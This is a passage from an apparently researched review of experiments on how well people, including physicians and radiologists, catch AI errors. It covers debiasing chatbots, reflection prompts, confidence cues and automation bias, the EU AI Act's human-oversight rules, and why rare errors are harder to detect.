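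- **Sunk costs.** Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room free. Half had already paid $300 that they could not get back, and half had paid only $30 and owed the rest.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver had taken the route that makes drivers late 11% of the time, not the one that makes them late 15% of the time. Half of the participants read that the passenger caught the flight and half that the passenger missed it. They then chose a route for the next trip.
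- **Anchoring.** Participants guessed how many babies are born in the US each day, after saying whether the number was above or below a random figure of 100 or 50,000. The right answer is about 9,900.

The fifth task was to decide whether it is morally acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it.

| Gap between the two versions | No AI | Optional AI | Answering AI | Reflective AI |
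|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: fall in choice of the cheap option | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs: choice of the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: choice of the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: median guess | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| Moral dilemma: switching compared with shoving | 71 points | 66 points | 67 points | 56 points |

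The answering AI significantly reduced the effects of sunk costs, outcomes and anchors, but the reflective AI did not reliably reduce any of them. The reflective AI's result on the births question is unsurprising, because people can't learn a number they don't know by reflecting.

A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The hotel was the worse choice however much the club had already paid. BIT's estimates imply that among people who had paid $300, 52% kept the hotel without AI, 32% with the answering AI and 53% with the reflective AI. Among people who had paid $30, the figures were 23%, 16% and 29%. The gap was slightly smaller with the reflective AI than without AI only because more people chose the hotel when they had paid little. Similarly, the reflective AI's gap shrank in the taxi results because more people picked the worse route after a successful trip.

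The reflective AI had a significant effect only on the moral dilemma, where people judged the two cases more alike. They were about as willing as the group without AI to switch the train, but the share who accepted shoving the man rose from about 14% to 27%. BIT's text and its regression table describe this comparison differently, so it is unclear exactly whose answers it covers. Greater consistency is also not necessarily an improvement because, as BIT notes, some moral theories hold that using a person's body to stop a train is worse than diverting it.

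On the decoy task, the answering AI made the bias worse. In BIT's own tests, Pip sometimes explained that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive subscription, then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. This is the closest the trial came to testing bad advice. The trial measured bias in people's decisions, not whether they could detect AI errors, so its results provide no d′.

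### When people leave before the end

Many participants dropped out, especially in the groups with AI. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started finished the experiment, compared with 83% with the optional AI, 70% with the answering AI and 65% with the reflective AI. Messaging Pip and waiting up to ten seconds for each reply raised the median completion time from six minutes to almost ten.

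Random assignment makes groups similar at the start of a study, but they can differ by the end if different kinds of people drop out of each. Suppose 65 of every 100 people would finish under any conditions, and their average sunk-cost gap is 20 points. Another 29 would finish only without AI, and their average gap is 50 points. Among those who finished, the average gap would then be about 29 points in the group without AI and 20 in the reflective group, even if the AI had changed nobody's mind.

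The groups do seem to have come to differ. People who finished were younger than those who left and more likely to have above-average incomes. Half of the remaining reflective group had used a language model before, compared with 42% of the group without AI. BIT calculated that if the people who left would have given extreme answers, some of the effects on every task could, in the worst case, shrink substantially or reverse.

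The comparison between the answering and reflective AIs is more reliable because both groups had to send messages, took the same time and dropped out at similar rates. The answering AI's gap in outcome bias was significantly smaller than the reflective AI's. The similar dropout rates also suggest that people left mainly because they had to chat and wait, not because Pip asked them questions.

At the end, BIT removed the AI and gave everyone a new decoy problem about gym classes and a new sunk-cost problem about a cinema ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on either. This is weak evidence about whether reflection carries over, because the reflective AI had not reliably reduced either bias. The answering AI had reduced the sunk-cost bias, but its users showed no sign of having learned to avoid it themselves.

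### Planning before the AI writes

A prompt can also make people think about what they want before the AI produces anything. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 297 American workers. Each wrote two short reports with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working at a client company.

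For the first report, 153 people had a scaffold, a structure that supports someone through a task. After they typed a request, one panel showed questions about the main message, the intended reader, what the reader should do, and the scope. A second panel offered ways to divide up the work, including possible analyses, structures and issues to consider. The other 144 people had an ordinary chat window and an editable document. Nobody had the scaffold for the second report.

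GPT-5.4 graded the reports from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as clarity and feasibility. Reports written with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher on average. On the second report, people who had previously used the scaffold still scored 0.07 points higher. Both effects are small, at about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations.

The size of the scaffold's advantage is uncertain because human raters and an AI judge scored the reports differently. In an initial test, the AI judge was sensitive to headings and other formatting, which were more common in the scaffold group. Kewenig and colleagues therefore removed the formatting and graded the text again. They also asked people to rate 117 of the reports, and used 107 of these to compare the two kinds of grading. In that comparison, the human raters gave the scaffold group an advantage of more than 0.4 points on both reports, while the AI judge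 gave it an advantage of only about 0.07, which could be chance. The human raters saw the original formatting, so headings may have impressed them.

Neither the AI judge nor the human raters counted factual errors. One of the seven qualities was the credibility of the evidence, but a report can cite an invented statistic and still look credible. On the first report, human raters saw no advantage for the scaffold in the credibility of the evidence.

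The scaffold also seems to have changed how people wrote their requests. An AI scored the requests for the second report on whether they set clear goals and divided the task into parts. People who had used the scaffold earlier averaged 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the others. Anyone who pasted in the task's wording scored zero, as 37% of the scaffold group and 44% of the other group did. Among the rest, the averages work out at about 22.8 and 19.7, so less copying doesn't fully explain the difference.

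Among participants who returned three days later, 65% of scaffold users remembered the topic of their first report, compared with 46% of the others. For the second report, the figures were 54% and 38%. Only about half of the participants returned, but dropout was almost the same in both groups, unlike in BIT's trial. The estimates are still very imprecise. The test was easy, since people only had to name a topic and got credit even if they mixed up the two reports.

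The evidence for better metacognition is thinner. The scaffold reliably changed answers to only one of 13 questions about how people planned and monitored their work. Its users more often said they had broken the task into smaller steps, which the panels had made them do. Participants did not rate how likely particular statements in their reports were to be correct, so the experiment cannot show whether their calibration or metacognitive sensitivity improved. Scaffold users also found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding than people without the scaffold did.

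### An assistant that argues back

Tarafdar, Adam and Nguyen (2026) did measure factual accuracy in *How Reflection Enhances Task Factuality in the Use of Large Language Models*. They asked 280 people to write a short essay with a language model and randomly varied how the model interacted with them. Tarafdar explains in an interview with her business school, UMass Isenberg, that a "conversational" model's answers fit what the user already believes, while an "adversarial" model challenges those beliefs. Adam says in the University of Göttingen's *AI as a Sparring Partner* that such a model should offer counterarguments and point out weaknesses.

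The researchers also assessed how people thought during the task. The most accurate essays came from people who used an adversarial model and showed what the researchers call dialogic thinking, a willingness to question their own basic assumptions. But the researchers randomly assigned only the model's behaviour. People who think this way may also know more about the topic or try harder, so their thinking may not have caused the greater accuracy.

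More accurate essays also don't show that people caught the AI's mistakes, because the AI's feedback may have helped them fix their own. For example, a writer who says that delegates signed the US Constitution in 1776 may correct the date to 1787 after the model flags the error. To test whether writers can tell when the AI is wrong, researchers would need to see whether they reject its incorrect feedback but accept its correct feedback.

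*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) provides some independent evidence that disagreement helps. It compared eight styles of AI advice in a fact-checking task and found that adversarial styles improved accuracy, apparently because people examined the claims more closely. Two other styles, "Scaffold Explanation" and "Oracle", produced the largest gains. People did not prefer the styles that helped them most.

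Tarafdar advises users to ask a chatbot to argue with them. This needs no special interface, but people have to remember to do it.

### Does the habit last without the prompt?

An assistant that keeps asking people to reflect might teach them to do it unprompted, but De Jong (2026) argues in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that it could have the opposite effect. People may learn to answer a familiar question without thinking, much as they learn to ignore fixed warnings. Someone who reflects only when the software asks also gets no practice at noticing when an answer needs a closer look. If their employer then switches to a tool that doesn't prompt them, they have no habit of reflecting on their own.

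This is an argument about what could happen, not a finding. The reverse is also plausible, since people who hear a question often enough may start asking it themselves. As de Jong points out, most studies of reflection with AI last only one session, so they can't show which happens.

Removing the prompt is also a different test from removing the AI. BIT and the fraction-practice trial both removed the AI. In the fraction-practice trial, notes about people's use of an assistant slightly improved their later scores. Kewenig and colleagues removed only the scaffold, which is closer to what happens when someone switches chatbots. Their participants kept some of the benefit, but they had no time to become dependent on the scaffold, because they used it once, for about half an hour, and started the second report in the same session.

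Two longer studies tested whether help from an AI improves people's later judgment of news and rumours. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) asked 961 American adults to judge claims as true, false or unproven. One group explored the evidence with an AI that guided them through the steps of fact-checking. Another read the AI's verdict with its supporting evidence, a third searched on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, those who returned judged new claims without the AI.

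| Group | Correct in first session | Correct on new claims ten days later | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 84% | 59% | 75% |
| AI verdict | 84% | 61% | 71% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 61% | 67% |
| Own search | 73% | 77% | 46% |

Guidance helped people a great deal while they had it, but afterward they were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. This comparison is fairly strong because the researchers randomly assigned people to the first three groups in the table. It is less clear whether the study tested guidance without an answer, because Churina and colleagues say in one place that the guided version withheld a verdict and in another that it eventually gave one.

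The success of people who searched for themselves is harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues recruited this group later, and fewer than half of its members returned. They calculate that it would still have outperformed the AI groups under worst-case assumptions about who left, but they could not rule out other differences between the groups. If practice explains the result, doing the whole task unaided teaches more than following an assistant through it.

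Churina and colleagues also report that people who had received guidance kept using more fact-checking strategies. Their measure doesn't establish this because it records the size of the change between the two sessions but not its direction. Someone who abandoned every new strategy could get the same score as someone who adopted even more.

The other study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, they judged some real and fabricated news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. On the new items, accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first.

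Almost all of the decline came from fabricated items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. This suggests that people got worse at telling real news from fake, since if they had only become more willing to believe news, they should have accepted more of the real items too. But there was no group without the chatbot, and each session used different items, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot, or people may have been tired. At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, the decline was only 7 points and could have been due to chance.

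Rani and colleagues also looked for signs that some conversations taught people more than others. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions scored better at spotting fabricated news before that day's discussion (correlation 0.46). The researchers suggest that such questions may help people learn. But those scores include the first session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot. The chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

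## Physicians facing wrong diagnoses: training and answer-specific warnings

Most people in these experiments had no special knowledge for checking the AI's answer, whereas physicians do, and hospitals can also train them before they use a chatbot. If careful thought is enough to catch AI errors, trained physicians should be among the people best able to catch them.

### Twenty hours of training

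In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, tested how AI-trained physicians respond to wrong AI advice. The 44 participants in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

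The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's original recommendations and another 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers graded the possible diagnoses each physician gave, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
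|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were right. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group would have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their loss on the flawed cases would be closer to 40 points.

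Some physicians probably handled the flawed cases well and others very badly. Scores had a standard deviation of 30.5 points in the group with errors and 19.7 in the group without. An equal loss on every flawed case would have raised the standard deviation only to about 23.

The trial shows that physicians can finish a course on evaluating AI output and still do much worse when the output is wrong. It does not show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Untrained physicians might have done far worse, or equally badly. There is some reason not to assume the course helped, since people who reported more technical knowledge of AI in the study by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their scores more. To measure the effect of training, researchers would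 have to give both trained and untrained physicians a mixture of right and wrong advice.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14-point gap is between physicians given wrong advice and physicians given right advice. A wrong recommendation doesn't lower the score of a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway, but that physician still scores lower than a colleague who was given the correct one. This could account for a good part of the gap. In the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians averaged 71.4% if they could consult a language model and 42.6% if they had only conventional resources. The scores from the two trials may not be directly comparable, but a benefit that large suggests that some of the physicians who saw planted errors scored lower because they lacked correct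 advice, not because they abandoned a correct diagnosis.

That earlier trial does not isolate the effect of training either, since everyone in it was trained. Comparing it with a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues would not isolate that effect, because the two trials differed in much more than training, including who took part. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 made no reliable difference to 50 physicians (76% with it, 74% without).

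### How far expertise protects

An older experiment gives a better idea of what professional experience is worth. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

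| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Lowest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column comes from the published percentages. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a right suggestion, or a right rating after a wrong one, must have rejected the suggestion. The true d′ could be higher, because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating.

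The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be right as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong on more than half of those images.

The setting probably exaggerated the problem. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez would expect from a system in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Radiologists can also benefit from a good system. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 105,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Still, the experiment shows that radiologists who know how to read a mammogram don't always use that knowledge after seeing an AI suggestion.

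### A traffic light for each diagnosis

In 2026 Qazi's team tried attaching a warning to particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues:

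- **Benchmark accuracy.** A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. It was the same for every case.
- **Case rating.** Each recommendation carried a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

The rating was the average confidence of three language models that assessed the recommendation. ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which lists the trial's registration under the same title, identifies them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was ChatGPT's own model. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, confidence levels of 95%, 80% and 65% would average 80% and produce a red light.

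Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = .016), so the benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large. The score depends heavily on naming the right disease. Under the registration, which Syfrah (2026) also reproduces, the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, and each supporting finding or next step earns at most one. In the plan for the 2025 trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the top diagnosis earned only two points. Because of this difference, comparing the two trials' scores cannot show whether the cues undid the damage found in 2025.

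The 7.6-point difference is also an average over three cases with right advice and three with wrong advice, so very different results could produce it. The cues might have added about 15 points on the wrong recommendations and changed nothing on the right ones, or they might have added 20 points on the wrong ones and cost 5 on the right ones by making physicians doubt all the recommendations. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points and the second would lower it by about 2.5. The researchers planned to compare cases with different coloured lights, which would come close to showing which pattern occurred.

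### New evidence compared with a second look

When physicians answer a reflection prompt such as "What could be wrong with this diagnosis?", they draw on their training, the case notes and the text of the recommendation. The case rating adds new information, because a red light means that other assessors doubt that particular recommendation.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much such a cue could add. If the cue's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, and the person gives each source the right weight, then:

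d′ (combined) = √[d′ (person)² + d′ (cue)²]

The user in the 1,000-answer example had a d′ of 0.8 and could handle at most about 805 answers correctly. Suppose each answer also came with a cue with a d′ of 1.0, roughly what Steyvers and colleagues found for language models' internal probabilities. The combined d′ would be 1.28, and the maximum would rise to about 832. The user would only have to take the cue into account, without becoming more reflective.

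A reflection prompt can raise d′ only if people have relevant evidence that they are not using. A physician who skimmed the notes, for example, may reread them and find a test result that rules out the AI's diagnosis. Someone with no medical knowledge who answers the same question has much less to find. Feedback on a person's own confidence has a similar limit, because people learn from it how often they are right, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

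ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, like a fixed reminder, could not show physicians which recommendations to examine. It could still change how readily they accepted recommendations overall, or lead them to read everything more carefully. The trial presented both cues together, so we can't attribute the benefit to the traffic light alone. No group received a reflection prompt instead of the cues, so the trial did not compare the two approaches.

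The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not rating its own mistake when it rated an altered recommendation, and it could well have produced the right diagnosis. If ChatGPT itself made a mistake about a patient, GPT-5.1 would be more likely to approve it, and models from other companies might make the same mistake. The light would then be least reliable on the cases that were hardest for all three models.

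### When the warning is wrong

People tend to follow a cue whether or not it is right. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles.

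On eight puzzles the label was helpful: it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. The AI was moderately confident on the remaining five.

The next table shows how often people made the harmful choice relative to the helpful one. The first column of figures covers people who started with a wrong answer when the AI was right, and the second covers people who started with a right answer when the AI was wrong. A value above 1 means the harmful choice was more common.

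| AI's stated confidence | Stayed wrong, relative to accepting right advice | Gave up a right answer, relative to keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 |

A false alarm, meaning low confidence in a right answer, led most people to turn down help they needed. False reassurance, meaning high confidence in a wrong answer, made people much more likely to give up a right answer than low confidence did. False alarms look like the bigger problem here partly because few participants had a right answer to lose. The puzzles were hard, and people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of them alone. A physician who is usually right without help is more at risk from false reassurance.

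Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but they judged each label by whether it suited the individual answer. This is closer to sensitivity, which warnings depend on, than to calibration in the usual sense.

Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven times, which is hardly better than chance, but people still followed it. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when a label was misleading, because they rated the AI as slightly less useful on those puzzles (2.09 out of 4, compared with 2.21). However, anyone who sensed this could have ignored the label, and the table shows little evidence that many did.

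Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so some of the measured difference between helpful and misleading labels may come from the puzzles themselves. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off without them.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians also treat an AI's cited sources as a cue. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. Before making a final choice, they had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support the AI's answer, which is a more specific reflection prompt than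 most.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from having a second try. The results were less encouraging in the cases where reliance mattered. The d′ and c values in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
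| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| d′ | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.56 | −0.91 |

Physicians' criterion for accepting advice shifted greatly with apparent support. They accepted most advice that a source seemed to support and rejected most other advice. On average this helped them, because the AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases, after stopping to examine the evidence. Chanda and colleagues think many such passages were about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

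These estimates are rough because they rest on only 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong and the physician had been right. The physicians also judged for themselves which passages were supportive, so someone already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources generously. In that case, the apparent support did not cause the change of mind. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose showing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

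A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images, with and without AI prompts that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But its baseline was the same readers working unaided, so the loss of good advice cannot explain the drop, although it can explain some of the gap in the 2025 trial.

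## How far ordinary people can be relied on to catch AI errors

Physicians and radiologists accepted many wrong AI suggestions even though they had the knowledge to question them. Most people who check AI answers know less about the subject than these doctors did. The European Union's AI Act still requires human checking for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

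### What EU law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. To the same extent, they must be able to keep in mind that people tend to trust such output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this double check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

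Article 4 covers AI systems of every kind and originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, weakened this duty because lawmakers thought it too burdensome, especially for small firms. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, confirms that the law requires no standard course or certificate. It still advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

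The amendments left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
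| Human oversight (Article 14) for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. Systems already on the market when it starts to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither article does much for someone at home who asks a chatbot about a blood test, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and Article 4 covers people who use AI for an organisation.

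Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for effective oversight but sets no test for it, such as a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address this requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias.

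Knowing that AI makes mistakes probably does little on its own to help people catch them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of about 1,500 people, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. But this knowledge doesn't show people which answers are wrong. The sceptical instruction that Peters and Scharlau tested didn't either, and it barely changed how much wrong advice people rejected.

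### The case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including the first draft of the AI Act. Most of the algorithms he discusses produce risk scores or predictions, not text. Governments let officials use them on the condition that a person can correct the algorithms' mistakes. Green argues that people can't do this reliably, so the condition makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt.

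His evidence covers the main things that policies expect of overseers, which are also in Article 14:

- **Overriding the algorithm.** Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention.
- **Understanding it.** Explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more.
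- **Not relying on it too much.** Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Green's main legal example is a 2016 case, *Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that assesses defendants' risk, in sentencing. Judges had to keep their own discretion, and the scores had to come with a list of known concerns about COMPAS, in effect a fixed warning. Green objects that neither the warning nor the judges' discretion made the scores more accurate, so a court that doubted their quality should have kept them out of sentencing.

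Green also worries that an agency can take credit when an algorithm works and blame the human overseer when it fails, even though the overseer had no say in its design. He would instead require agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval.

Much of this evidence is convincing, but it does not show that human checking protects nobody, because unreliable overseers can still catch some errors. In most of the experiments that gave people both right and wrong advice, they rejected the wrong advice more often. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence about judges is also hard to interpret, because there is no known correct answer to compare a detention decision with. A higher detention rate shows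 that judges changed the outcome, but not how often they were wrong.

The disagreement is smaller than it first seems. Green would accept oversight that had passed a test, and Langer and colleagues have proposed a way to test it, by measuring how well overseers tell wrong outputs from right ones. His claim about false security is harder to settle, because he supports it with cases such as *Loomis* and doesn't compare governments that have oversight rules with governments that don't. Still, an agency that cites overseers as a safeguard before anyone has tested them is assuming that they can catch errors.

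### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Most experiments on AI advice include far more errors than people meet in ordinary use. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, half of the cases that some physicians saw, and nearly all of the film questions. Google's search summaries were wrong about 9% of the time in February 2026, and an employer may have tested a workplace system until its errors were much rarer. Experiments can also understate how well people catch errors, because participants often can't look anything up and lose little by being wrong.

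Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss at least 40% of them. It cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses.

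When targets are rare, people miss more of them mostly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one, rather than because they get worse at telling targets from non-targets. They usually raise fewer false alarms too. Being stricter is partly sensible, because the best criterion gets stricter as errors get rarer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold for rejecting an AI's answer, β*, is 3 when 25% of its answers are wrong and 49 when 2% are. But a strict criterion is dangerous when missing an error does far more harm than checking a correct answer.

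The effect may be weaker for chatbot users, who seldom find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people became less willing to report rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without this feedback, they became more willing to report a target. But a user who keeps checking answers and finding them correct does get feedback, and learns from it to expect few errors.

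Knowing that targets are rare may be enough to make people miss many of them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in advance and got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average.

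In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for target letters in images where a mock AI model had drawn boxes around supposed targets. When the model was more accurate, they did better overall but accepted more of the boxes it had drawn around the wrong letter. A more accurate AI can therefore reduce total errors while making people less likely to catch those that remain.

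Asking people to slow down or work in pairs may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tested, including these two. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The evidence on slowing down is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in people's criterion for reporting a target.

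A reflection prompt might help if people miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that this is the main cause. A well-timed question could bring a reviewer's attention back, at least until answering it became routine.

The most relevant test of a prompt is a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, although it had people judge cells rather than an AI's answers. It ran on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images, and cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Some people gave a yes-or-no answer, while others stated the probability that a cell was cancerous. Asking for probabilities reduced misses, and so did showing more cancerous cells among the practice images that came with feedback. The researchers then corrected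 the probabilities statistically, because people had systematically underestimated the rare cells, and this substantially improved both accuracy and calibration. Much of the benefit therefore came from a correction made after people had given their judgments.

### One reviewer and 10,000 outputs

An example shows how much the rarity of errors matters, even if a reviewer's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. One reviewer reads them all and rejects 27% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. These rates are illustrative. The 27% matches how often people using cognitive forcing found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong about a meal. The 5% is an assumption, much lower than the false-alarm rate in that experiment.

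Consider a reviewer who rejects 27% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer would reject 54 wrong outputs and 490 right ones. Only about one in ten rejections would be a real error, and 146 errors would pass. In a laboratory trial with the same number of outputs but 25% of them wrong, the reviewer would reject 675 wrong outputs and 375 right ones, so nearly two-thirds of the rejections would be real errors. The reviewer's d′, a measure of the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, is about 1.03 in both settings.

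The office rejects about nine correct outputs for every error it stops. This reviewer could still be well worth having if a rejection only means that a colleague spends two minutes checking a document, but probably not if it means turning down a valid claim for benefits.

The reviewer would also catch fewer errors if seeing so few made the reviewer more reluctant to reject outputs. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2% while d′ stayed the same, the reviewer would reject only 196 correct outputs, but would catch about 31 errors instead of 54.

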